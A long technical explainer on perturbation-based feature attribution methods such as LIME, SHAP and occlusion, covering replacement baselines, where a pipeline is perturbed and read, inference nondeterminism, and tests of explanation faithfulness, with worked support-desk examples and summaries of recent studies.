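| Random noise | 1,388 |

All three generated sets were about as close as real portraits, and portraits with black patches were further away than photographs of unrelated subjects. But a perturbation can score well for realism by removing very little, which is probably why the average-colour fill did almost as well as the generators. The portraits were only 64 pixels wide, so giving a small segment its own average colour hardly changes them.

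POMELO's explanations overlapped more with hand-drawn outlines of the hair than LIME's did. Ademi and colleagues acknowledge that this shows agreement with people's expectations, not necessarily with the network's reasoning. If every blond person in the training data had blue eyes, the generator would change hair and eyes together, and the explanation would highlight both even if the network used only hair. This is the same problem as with the two identical columns, and Ademi and colleagues say that POMELO explains the model and the data together. Tests that delete the highest-scoring pixels did not settle which method was best, because each method tended to do best when the test used the same kind of replacement as the method did.

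Generation also takes time. Producing 1,000 perturbed portraits took about 2 seconds with simple fills, 5 with the flow and 35 with the diffusion model. If the pipeline needs a second per run, 1,000 images take about 17 minutes, so even 35 seconds adds little. With a fast classifier, generation could take up most of the total time. The generator also needs training data similar to the model's own, which someone with only black-box access may not have. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) objects that the generator adds another black-box model to the explanation. An odd score may then come from either model.

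Generative models do not always improve the result. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, tested them in Integrated Gradients, a gradient method that adds up the output's slopes along a path from a baseline image to the real one. Recent versions use generative models to choose the baseline and to route the path through more realistic images. On three datasets and two classifiers, a straight path from plain random noise matched or beat two such versions. Averaging over several noise images worked best overall, ranking first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures. Giving each image a generated baseline made for a different image improved results on the deletion test.

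This evidence does not apply directly to LIME or SHAP, because Integrated Gradients moves all the pixels together and never has to replace some features while leaving others unchanged. It is still a reason to test any generative replacement against one that needs less compute, such as random noise or randomly chosen training images, before adopting the generator.

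## Where the pipeline is perturbed and where its output is read

The replacement for a removed feature can affect the output only through the stages between the point where the input is perturbed and the point where the output is read. An attribution therefore describes all of those stages, not the model alone. Changing either point can change the scores even when the model and the input stay the same.

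### From a score to a queue

The support desk's last stage is a rule that assigns each message to a queue. Suppose it sends every message that scores 0.60 or more to an urgent queue. A user can measure the output after this rule instead of before it, counting 1 for the urgent queue and 0 for the ordinary one. Only three coalitions reach 0.60: "refund" with "urgent", "reimburse" with "urgent", and all three words. Adding the words one at a time now gives:

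| Order of adding | "refund" adds | "reimburse" adds | "urgent" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund, reimburse, urgent | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| refund, urgent, reimburse | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| reimburse, refund, urgent | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| reimburse, urgent, refund | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| urgent, refund, reimburse | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| urgent, reimburse, refund | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.167** | **0.167** | **0.667** |

For the urgency score, the money words had the largest Shapley values, at 0.233 each, against 0.133 for "urgent". For the queue, the value for "urgent" is four times that of either money word. The first money word raises the score from 0.10 to 0.50, which is still below the threshold. "Urgent" then adds 0.20, which takes the message over the threshold. If the threshold were 0.40, either money word would be enough, and the Shapley values would be 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

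*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives an example in which the most important feature for the score has no effect on the decision. A model scores three yes-or-no features as x₁ + x₂ + 10x₁x₃ + 10x₂x₃, and the system acts if the score is at least 1. When all three features are 1, their Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10 for the score, but 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the decision. This is because x₃ adds to the score only when x₁ or x₂ is 1, and either of those is enough to reach the threshold without x₃.

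A decision can also depend on more than one model. A retailer might decide who gets a promotion by multiplying each customer's predicted probability of buying by the predicted size of the purchase. An attribution for the probability leaves out any feature that affects only the predicted size.

Even when scores are computed for the decision itself, they do not show which changes would reverse it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues recommend looking for sets of features whose removal changes the decision, where removing only part of the set would not. Our message has two such sets: "urgent" by itself, and the two money words together. The Shapley values can't identify these sets, because a rule that chose the urgent queue for any message with "urgent" *or* both money words would give the same 0.167, 0.167 and 0.667, yet under that rule deleting "urgent" alone would not change the decision.

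A customer who asks why a reply took so long needs an explanation of the queue, while an engineer checking the model needs an explanation of the score. The queue is also less detailed than the score, because it changes only when the score crosses 0.60. If a message scores 0.95, deleting any single word may leave it above 0.60, and then every occlusion score measured on the queue is zero.

Attribution scores also depend on the scale used for the model's output. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) makes this choice explicit by writing the value function as v(S) = g(f(x_S)), where g converts the model's raw output into the number to explain. Many classifiers can report either a probability p or its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In probability, a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 is twenty times as large as a rise from 0.98 to 0.99, but in log-odds the two are similar, at 0.85 and 0.70. The *Explanations*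 documentation for CaTabRa, a library for analysing tables, warns that its SHAP scores may use either scale, depending on the type of model, so users can't easily combine scores from different models.

### Raw columns, encoded columns and embeddings

Where the pipeline is perturbed matters just as much. Suppose the support desk also records whether each message came by email, phone or chat. Most models need numbers, so a *one-hot encoder* turns this column into three, with a 1 for the channel used and a 0 for the others. An email becomes (1, 0, 0) and a phone call (0, 1, 0).

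Suppose a user explains an email by perturbing the three encoded columns separately, with the phone call as background. Some coalitions produce (1, 1, 0), a message that came through two channels at once, and others produce (0, 0, 0), a message that came through none. Half of all coalitions produce one of these two vectors, which the encoder could never output.

Hwang and colleagues avoid the problem in their study of repeated SHAP runs by treating the preprocessing and the model as one function, f(x) = g(T(x)), where x is the raw row, T is the preprocessing and g is the model. When the explainer changes "email" to "phone" in the raw row, the encoder sets all three columns consistently. The channel also gets one score instead of three.

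The difference affects the scores as well as the realism of the inputs. Suppose a model fast-tracks a message if the email column is 1, the phone column is 0 and the customer has a premium contract. Take an email from a premium customer, with a phone call from an ordinary customer as background:

- With raw columns, there are two features, channel and contract, and the model needs both. Each gets 0.5.
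- With encoded columns, there are three features that matter, and the model needs all of them. Each gets 0.333, so the two channel columns total 0.667.

Checking the phone column is redundant, because a real email never has a 1 there. Without that check, the channel would get 0.5 at either perturbation point, so the extra 0.167 reflects only how the model handles impossible inputs.

Adding up the scores of one-hot columns is nevertheless common. By default, CaTabRa explains the model alone and then passes the scores back to the raw columns. It adds up one-hot scores, leaves scores unchanged through scaling and gives zero to any column that an earlier stage dropped. Its documentation warns that the scores may then no longer add up to the output. If CaTabRa can't pass scores back through some stage, it runs KernelSHAP on the whole pipeline, which can be very slow.

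Perturbing raw columns can be faster than perturbing encoded ones, because there are fewer of them. If one of ten raw columns expands into thirty encoded columns, the number of coalitions rises from 1,024 to about 550 billion. But perturbing later in the pipeline shortens each run. If looking up a customer's record takes 0.9 seconds and the model takes 0.1, then 1,000 runs take about 17 minutes with the lookup and less than two minutes without it. Without the lookup, the explanation omits any effect that a word has through it.

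Someone who controls the encoding can also use it to hide what a model relies on. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict income from raw ages, then kept the model fixed and grouped ages only in the data given to SHAP. In one person's explanation, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth. Many people share an age group such as "under 50", even though few may share an exact age such as 30, so replacing one person's age group with another's often changes nothing. The researchers also searched for the age groups that would hide age best. With two groups, about 11% of explanations for the income data no longer added up to the model's original prediction, which a careful auditor might notice. With seven groups, this fell to about 5%.

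In their scenario, the vendor processes the data before giving it to the auditor. An auditor who could change raw ages and run the deployed pipeline would not depend on the vendor's grouping. But if the deployed pipeline also groups ages before the model receives them, a low score for age may be correct.

With text, the encoded numbers may not correspond to individual words. *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines* (Karlaš, Dao and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical pipeline with a stage that hashes a text column into 100 numbers. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, about 100 words would share each number, so a score for that number would not identify any one of them.

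Language models convert each piece of text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers. Setting a word's embedding to zeros tests something different from deleting the word. Deletion shifts every later word one position earlier, while zeroing keeps their positions but gives the model an embedding that probably matches no word.

### Stages that undo or distort a change

An earlier perturbation point keeps the features meaningful, but the stages after it can alter the perturbation before it reaches the model.

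Scaling changes what a baseline means. Suppose a stage subtracts the average age, 40, and divides by the standard deviation, 10. Setting age to zero after this stage represents a 40-year-old, while setting it to zero before the stage represents a newborn, which the model receives as −4. Similarly, zero is black in a raw photograph but usually close to the average colour after scaling.

**Imputation**, which fills in missing values, can restore what the user removed. In the earlier web form example, the database stores the billing box twice, in columns X₁ and X₂, and the model reads only X₁. If the user blanks X₁ and the pipeline fills the gap with the column's average, the output for a customer who ticked the box falls from 1 to 0.5. If the pipeline instead predicts X₁ from X₂, it restores the 1 and the output doesn't change. The Shapley values are then 0.25 for each column, the same as with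 conditional replacement, even though the user didn't choose that method. To find out what the model reads, the user has to insert a value instead of a blank.

Imputation can also affect explanations when the original data is incomplete. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) studies records from several sites, some of which did not collect certain features. Filling the gaps before calculating Shapley values biased the results by an amount that depended on the coalition. The mean squared error was up to 3.1 times that of methods that left the gaps unfilled.

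**Text cleaning and tokenisation** can cancel a change or spread it. If a cleaning stage converts everything to lower case, changing "URGENT" to "urgent" correctly scores zero, because the pipeline ignores capitals. Tokenisation splits text into the pieces that a language model reads, and deleting one piece can change its neighbours. For example, a tokeniser might split "reimburse" into "re", "imb" and "urse". If the user deletes "imb" and tokenises the remaining text again, "reurse" may become "reu" and "rse". The deletion has then replaced the other two pieces as well, so the score for "imb" includes the effect of all three changes. Deleting whole words reduces this problem.

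Image resizing changes the size of the perturbation. If a pipeline shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 224, a 16-pixel patch on the original becomes less than one pixel wide and blends into its surroundings. A 16-pixel patch applied after resizing covers an area about 286 pixels wide in the original. If the pipeline also crops the edges, a patch placed there on the original can't affect the output.

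A simple check is to compare the model's input before and after the perturbation. If the two inputs are identical, an earlier stage of the pipeline removed the perturbation, and the zero score reflects that stage rather than the model's behavior.

### What else has to stay the same

An occlusion score compares two runs, and the difference is due to the feature only if nothing else relevant changed between them. In a running system, several things can:

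- *Model versions.* If the provider updates the model halfway through 1,000 runs, the earlier and later coalitions come from different models.
- *Caches.* A cache may return yesterday's stored output for the intact message, while every perturbed message goes to today's model.
- *Retrieved data.* A customer's record may change between runs. The test can even cause the change, for example if the pipeline counts how many messages a customer has sent this week and includes the test messages.
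- *Random seeds.* If a stage draws random numbers, two runs on the same input can differ.

If deleting the word "refund" leads the pipeline to look up a different record, the new record is part of the word's effect, and the user should let it change. A change is noise, however, if it happened because a colleague edited the record between runs. Freezing all the retrieved data removes both kinds of change, so the resulting attribution covers only what happens after the lookup.

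Rerunning the intact input at the end can reveal some of these problems, because its output should not have changed. Running the coalitions in random order also helps, because a gradual change will then not fall mainly on one feature. If another company runs part of the pipeline, the user may be unable to hold that part fixed.

A fixed seed does not guarantee that a language model will give the same output twice. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random choice of words but not small numerical differences between runs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of these differences to server load. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and batch size can change the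 order in which it adds numbers. Other people's requests can therefore change a user's output, even at temperature zero, the setting at which the model always picks the most likely next token.

In a test for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers. Rewriting the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them made all 1,000 answers identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted this approach. People who run their own models can use this approach, but users of a commercial interface depend on the provider. They can at least avoid sending the intact prompt alone and the perturbed prompts in one large batch, because the change in batch size would then coincide with the perturbation.

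The readout determines how much this numerical noise matters. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times on four mid-sized open models and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens. About 90% of these probabilities, most of them close to zero, varied by less than 0.01%, but roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, because the last step of the calculation amplifies small differences when the leading tokens are close and suppresses them when one token is far ahead. A readout near 0.5 is therefore more sensitive to noise than one near 0.99.

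### How noise hides a small effect

Suppose the urgency score varies randomly between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that deleting "please" really lowers it by 0.02. A comparison of two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2 = 0.071, more than three times the effect. Averaging k runs of each version divides this by √k. If the noise has a normal distribution and is independent from run to run, the results are:

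| Runs of each version | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance that "please" gets the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 | 39% |
| 4 | 0.035 | 29% |
| 25 | 0.014 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.2% |

For "urgent", which has an effect of 0.20, one run of each version is enough to reach the same 0.2%. The number of runs should therefore depend on the smallest effect the user cares about. For a twenty-word message, occlusion with 100 runs of each version takes 2,100 runs, or 35 minutes at one second each, instead of 21 seconds with one run of each.

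Testing many words also makes a false discovery more likely. If none of the twenty words had any effect, the highest of their single-run scores would still average about 0.09. A threshold can magnify the noise. If the urgent queue started at 0.69, a message with an average score of 0.70 would miss it in about 42% of runs.

Random outputs also break SHAP's guarantee that the scores add up to the difference between the full and empty outputs. As Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) explain in *llmSHAP*, the guarantee depends on each intermediate coalition's output appearing once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If "refund" alone scores 0.53 the first time and 0.46 the second, the two don't cancel, and the total for that order of adding features is off by 0.07. Storing the first output for each coalition and reusing it restores the guarantee and reduces the number of runs for ten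 features from 10,240 to 1,024. But Naudot and colleagues warn that it can make the system seem less random than it is. Averaging several runs reduces the noise, but it restores the guarantee only if the user stores and reuses each coalition's average. The user can also report the spread alongside the average.

If the output is text, there is no obvious number to average. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a test for whether a perturbation has changed the answers at all:

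1. Generate k answers to the original prompt and k to the perturbed one.
2. Measure how similar the original answers are to one another, and how similar they are to the perturbed answers. The similarity score comes from the answers' embeddings.
3. Calculate how far apart these two sets of similarities are.
4. Shuffle all 2k answers into two random groups many times, and repeat the calculation for each shuffle.

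If few shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The shuffles reuse the same answers, so they need no further pipeline runs. A negative result means only that the test found no difference in the chosen similarity measure. An answer could change from "approve" to "do not approve" while barely affecting that measure, so a user who cares about the decision should use the decision itself as the readout.

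## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Repeated runs can show that a score is not just noise, but not that an explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it matches what the system computes. Nobody can check this directly, because a neural network does not provide a list of the features it used. Most tests instead treat the explanation as a prediction, such as "deleting this word will lower the output", and check whether it comes true. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications that introduce tests of explanation quality and sorts the tests into 41 groups. One of the largest groups, with 75 publications, contains tests that delete features in order of importance.

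### Deleting features in order of importance

The deletion and insertion tests that Petsiuk and colleagues applied to RISE also work for text. The user deletes the words one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, runs the pipeline after each deletion and averages all the outputs, from the intact message to the empty one. The insertion test adds the words back to an empty message in the same order. As with images, a low average is better for deletion and a high one for insertion. In the support-desk message, "refund" and "reimburse" are interchangeable, which leaves three different orders:

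| Order | Outputs during deletion | Average | Outputs during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund, reimburse, urgent (Shapley values) | 0.70, 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10, 0.50, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.45 |
| urgent, refund, reimburse (occlusion) | 0.70, 0.50, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.40 |
| refund, urgent, reimburse | 0.70, 0.70, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10, 0.50, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.50 |

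The Shapley order beats occlusion on both tests. The third order does best on insertion but worst on deletion. Adding one money word and then "urgent" rebuilds the score fastest, so an order that starts this way does best on insertion. To do well on deletion, an order has to remove both money words early. No order is best on both tests, so if a paper reports only one, its choice of test can determine which method wins.

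*Comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency* express the same outputs as drops from the intact score. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, use comprehensiveness to mean the average drop during deletion and sufficiency to mean the average gap that remains during insertion. For these outputs, comprehensiveness is 0.30 for the Shapley order and 0.25 for occlusion. Sufficiency, for which lower is better, is 0.25 for the Shapley order and 0.30 for occlusion. Many studies measure only a few points on each curve, such as the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, but Kavak and Wachinger used 100 steps per image. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that computation grows in proportion to the number of steps.

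### Tests that share the explainer's perturbations

Deletion tests are partly circular, because they perturb inputs in much the same way as the explainers they evaluate. *Infidelity*, which checks the size of the scores as well as their order, makes this easy to see. As *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains, it treats the scores as predictions. If "refund" scores 0.233 and "urgent" scores 0.133, deleting both should lower the output by 0.367. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions:

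$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\Bigl[\bigl(\textstyle\sum_{i \in D} \phi_i - [v(N) - v(N \setminus D)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here D is the set of deleted words, N is the full message and φᵢ is the score of word i. Whoever runs the test chooses which deletions to include, and for the support-desk message this choice decides the winner:

| Words deleted at a time | Occlusion | LIME, equal weights | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
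| One | 0 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| Two | 0.120 | 0.030 | 0.024 |

Occlusion is perfect in the first row because it calculates its scores from single deletions. It does worst in the second row, where it predicts no change from deleting both money words but the score falls by 0.60. The first row is the right test for someone who wants to know the effect of a single edit, but it can't show that occlusion is a better explanation in general.

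An attribution method gains the same kind of advantage when it shares the test's baseline. Suppose a model adds two columns, and a customer has the values 3 and 2. If the test replaces values with zero, the first column matters more, by 3 to 2. If it replaces them with the column averages, say 2.5 and 0, the second matters more, by 2 to 0.5. For any linear model, occlusion with the test's baseline produces the best possible ranking. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves a related result for tests that add noise to features. In those tests, the best ranking for a linear model follows its coefficients, so plain gradients produce it.

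Ademi and colleagues saw the same pattern in their tests on portraits. A sensible precaution is to repeat the test with a replacement that none of the explainers used. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter et al. (2026) treat all such results as complementary evidence that depends on the test's settings.

Some tests avoid deleting whole words. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a software library for comparing explanations of text classifiers, uses "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which randomly hide part of each word's representation according to its score. But a method that gives high scores to many words may hide more of the message than one that highlights only a few. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects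 for the expected loss of information, so that methods don't gain or lose simply because they remove different amounts.

### Searching for the ranking that wins

If deletion and insertion results define a good explanation, a user could skip the explainer and search for the ranking with the best results. Zhou and Shah tried this on a model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. A sentence of average length, 19 words, has about 10¹⁷ possible rankings, so they used *beam search*. It tries every word in first place, keeps the 100 most promising partial rankings, extends each with every remaining word and repeats until the rankings are complete. The target was comprehensiveness minus sufficiency:

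| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search took 4.4 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME. Keeping only one partial ranking took 0.4 seconds and still reached 0.697. Zhou and Shah also prove that occlusion is the best possible method on two other metrics. One is whether deleting the top word changes the predicted class, and the other is how well the order of the scores matches the order of the drops from deleting each word alone.

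One objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Zhou and Shah concluded that their results largely answer this objection, because the search also did well on metrics it had not optimised. For example, deleting words in the order the search ranked them changed the predicted class after 25.2% of the words had been removed, compared with 28.1% for LIME. They recommend using the search as an explainer. Dembinsky and colleagues are more worried about circularity, and warn that a metric may be unreliable for evaluating explanations that were built to optimise it.

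Zhou and Shah are right that anyone who accepts these metrics as the definition of quality has little reason to prefer LIME. Their other metrics are weaker evidence because they also delete words from the same sentences and run the same model. A random ranking beat every method on one of these metrics, which Zhou and Shah attribute to a flaw in the metric. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the deletion and insertion curves directly for images, and evaluates the results with two kinds of perturbation because the choice of perturbation could affect the scores. A more independent test needs an answer that the explainer can't find by optimising the metric.

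### Planting a rule and looking for it

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by building a model that has to follow a known rule. Zhou and Shah gave review sentences random labels and then added text that matched the label, such as "terrible" for one class and "excellent" for the other. Nothing else in the sentence predicted the label, so a newly trained model could be accurate only by using the added text. They then measured the explanation's precision, which for a rule involving five words is the share of its five top-ranked words that belong to the rule.

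| Planted rule | Beam search | LIME | SHAP | Occlusion | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| A sentence added, both classes | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| A sentence added, one class only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Common words swapped throughout | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

The search was clearly best on only one of the four rules. It looks like a reasonable explainer, but its large lead on comprehensiveness and sufficiency overstated how much better it was than LIME. Low precision doesn't always mean the explainer is wrong. If the added sentence is "A total waste of time", the model's prediction may depend only on "waste", and an explanation that left out the other words would be correct.

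Testing an explainer on a model in which researchers have planted known rules doesn't show that the explainer is right about a deployed model, whose rules may be more complicated.

### Retraining after removal

ROAR (remove and retrain), which Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, addresses a different weakness of deletion tests. When an output falls after a deletion, the cause may be the loss of information or just the strangeness of the altered input. ROAR separates the two by training new models on altered data:

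1. Explain every example in the training and test data.
2. Remove the highest-scoring features from each example, say the top 10%, and put a fixed value in their place.
3. Train a new model on the altered data and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with larger shares, and compare the results with those from removing random features.

In ROAR, if the retrained models' accuracy falls faster than it does with random removal, the explainer found informative features. The retrained models have seen the fixed value many times in training, so it is no longer out of distribution for them. But they are not the model that the user wanted to explain. As in leave-one-covariate-out, a retrained model can switch to a redundant feature, so ROAR may give a low score to an explainer that correctly identified the feature the original model used. Dembinsky and colleagues also warn that retraining can change a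 model in uncontrolled ways.

### Stability under small changes

A stability test compares the explanation of an input with the explanation of a slightly changed copy. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, ran this test on models that predict malnutrition levels in regions of Madagascar. They made ten noisy copies of each of 30 records and scored stability from 0 to 1. With a random forest, SHAP scored 0.902 and LIME scored 0.700. The highest score was 0.978, for SHAP on another tree model, but some of those explanations were all zeros and so contained no information.

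An explanation can also be unstable because of the model. If a small change to a record moves it from one predicted class to another, a faithful explanation should change too. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that the usual tests confuse the explainer's stability with the model's, and proposes a metric based on similar outputs instead of similar inputs.

Ralinirina and colleagues average stability with a measure of fidelity to produce a single "Trust Score", which hides a mistake in the fidelity measure. Their fidelity formula gives 1 when removing the top features leaves the prediction *unchanged*, but they interpret a high value as a sign that those features matter. For LIME on a neural network, removing the top three features changed the prediction by about 2% on average, while removing 82 of the 83 features changed it by 27%. This suggests that LIME's top three features were unimportant,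 yet their fidelity score was 0.984.

### What the tests cost

The tests differ greatly in how much new computation they need:

| Test | New pipeline runs | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| How concentrated the scores are, or how well they match words that people highlighted | none | none |
| Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness, sufficiency | one per step | none |
| Infidelity | one per deletion tested | none |
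| Stability | a full explanation for each altered copy | none |
| Rule planted in a prompt | a full explanation for each test case | none |
| Rule planted in training data | a full explanation for each test case | one model per rule |
| ROAR | a full explanation for each training and test example | one or more models per method and share removed |

The tests in the first row are nearly free, but they don't measure faithfulness.

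Suppose an explanation takes 1,000 pipeline runs. Testing its stability by also explaining nine slightly altered copies of the input brings the total to 10,000 runs, and a 20-step deletion curve for the original adds 20. For 100 inputs, that is 1,002,000 runs, which take about 5.8 days at half a second each, one after another. The stability test accounts for about nine-tenths of that time, and without it the job takes about 14 hours. Running the pipeline in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

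ROAR takes far more computation. Explaining 10,000 training messages once would take ten million runs, or 58 days, before any retraining. ROAR also requires the training data and control over training, so someone with only black-box access can't use it.

### When the metrics disagree

The largest comparison so far suggests that a single metric is a poor basis for choosing an explainer. The LATEC benchmark, from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), applied 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics to photographs and scans, three-dimensional medical volumes, and point clouds (objects described by points in space). It covered 7,560 combinations, with several models and datasets for each type of input.

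The metrics often conflicted. On images, occlusion ranked second of 17 on one faithfulness metric and sixteenth on another. For occlusion and three other methods, only about 27% of cases showed significantly more agreement between metrics than random rankings would. The metrics agreed much more often about KernelSHAP, which most of them ranked near the bottom. The median faithfulness rank on images was 15 for KernelSHAP and 16 for LIME. On point clouds, however, LIME had the best average rank of the 14 methods tested.

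Klein and colleagues advise against LIME and KernelSHAP for high-dimensional inputs, partly because the results depend on how the user divides the image. This is sound advice for anyone using a standard grid or standard superpixels. But both methods gave one score to each segment, whereas many of the methods they were compared with scored single pixels, so some of the gap probably reflects the segments rather than the formulas. Klein and colleagues recommend starting with Expected Gradients, a gradient method that averages over many baselines. They describe it as consistently among the top methods for faithfulness and stability, but its average faithfulness rank on point clouds was eighth of 14.

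Averaging over many metrics reduces the influence of any one of them, but only if they measure different things. On the medical volumes, three of LATEC's eleven faithfulness metrics ranked all 17 methods in the same order, so an average may count one result three times. LATEC also ranks methods only against one another, so the top-ranked method could still be unfaithful.

Comparisons for text show similar conflicts. When Dhaini and colleagues tested eight methods on film reviews, plain gradients did best on two of the four faithfulness metrics, LIME did best on the third, and DeepLIFT, another gradient-based method, did best on the fourth.

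Dembinsky and colleagues found that 18 of their 41 groups of metrics directly address faithfulness, with no accepted way to choose among them. Few metrics have a threshold for a good result. The researchers suggest using several complementary metrics and comparing every result with that of a random explanation, because a score means little alone. In Zhou and Shah's test, a random ranking had a comprehensiveness of 0.218, so a method that scored 0.25 would be only slightly better than random.

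### An audit of fast decision models

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, November 2026) applied many of these tests to *typed decision models*, which are language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Companies can use them to route requests or screen prompts, much as the support desk scores its messages. They need only one pass per answer, so perturbation is fairly quick. A SHAP explanation with 512 coalitions took between 13 and 54 seconds on five of the seven models. Testing the explanations of 100 inputs still required about 120,000 runs per model.

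On ordinary text, LIME and SHAP had higher comprehensiveness than leave-one-out. All three explainers removed words by deleting them, as the test did. Delaunay repeated the test on one model, replacing each word with a placeholder instead of deleting it, and LIME and SHAP still beat leave-one-out on every task. Their advantage therefore didn't depend on removing words the same way as the test. On one task, however, LIME scored higher than SHAP with deletion but lower with the placeholder.

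Delaunay also planted rules, but in the question put to the model, which made retraining unnecessary. One rule told the model to classify any patient as needing immediate care if the medical note contained the code word "saffron". Models with at least 3 billion parameters followed such rules about 84% to 96% of the time, and the two smaller models did so much less often. Delaunay therefore explained only cases in which the model had obeyed. The table shows what share of the top-ranked words were the code words:

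| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Either of two code words | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Any of three code words | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Both of two code words | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Leave-one-out failed on the second and third rules because the code words were redundant, like "refund" and "reimburse".

#### AND rules and OR rules

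KernelSHAP found the code words under every rule, but its scores could not show how the words combined. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 if *either* of two words is present. Each word then has a Shapley value of 0.5, the same as if the output rose only when *both* were present. Yet deleting one word has no effect in the first case and reverses the decision in the second. Any method that gives one score per word and treats the two words alike has this problem.

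The interaction between the words does separate the two rules:

> v(both) − v(first word only) − v(second word only) + v(neither)

This is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR rule and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the AND rule. The check takes four runs. When Delaunay applied it to the true pair of code words, the sign was correct in 98% to 100% of cases.

#### Clipped probabilities

Usually the user doesn't know the pair in advance. Delaunay therefore took the five highest-scoring words, ran all 32 of their coalitions and checked whether the interactions revealed both the right words and the right type of rule. The success rate depended on whether the readout was a probability or its log-odds:

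| Rule | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two code words | 87.7% | 97.5% |
| Any of three code words | 82.5% | 96.3% |
| Both of two code words | 100% | 91.1% |

Log-odds help with OR rules because the output is already close to 1, where a small fall in probability is a large fall in log-odds. With an AND rule, one code word alone leaves the probability close to 0, where log-odds exaggerate differences that don't matter. Log-odds have no lower limit, so Delaunay raised every probability below 0.0001 to that value. Even then, probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.001 differ by 2.3 in log-odds, although both mean a clear "no". Delaunay suggests running the four-run check first, then using log-odds for an OR pair and probabilities for an AND pair.

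#### The empty baseline

SHAP's baseline in the audit was an empty text, which a deployed model would rarely receive. Nearly empty texts often got probabilities close to 0, and these strongly influenced scores calculated in log-odds. On a yes-or-no task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, SHAP had a comprehensiveness of 0.497 with log-odds and 0.563 with probabilities. Delaunay recommends replacing the empty text with neutral text from the same field but did not test this, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the baseline.

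### A stage, the whole pipeline and the reader

A test result applies only to the perturbation point and readout used in the test. For the support desk's urgency score, the Shapley order beat occlusion's order on the deletion test, 0.40 to 0.45. The result reverses when the test measures the queue instead, counting 1 for urgent and 0 for ordinary, with the threshold at 0.60. The Shapley order deletes "refund", "reimburse" and then "urgent", which gives 1, 1, 0, 0, an average of 0.50. Occlusion's order deletes "urgent" first, which gives 1, 0, 0, 0, an average of 0.25. The Shapley values for the score are still faithful to the model, but they explain the queue poorly.

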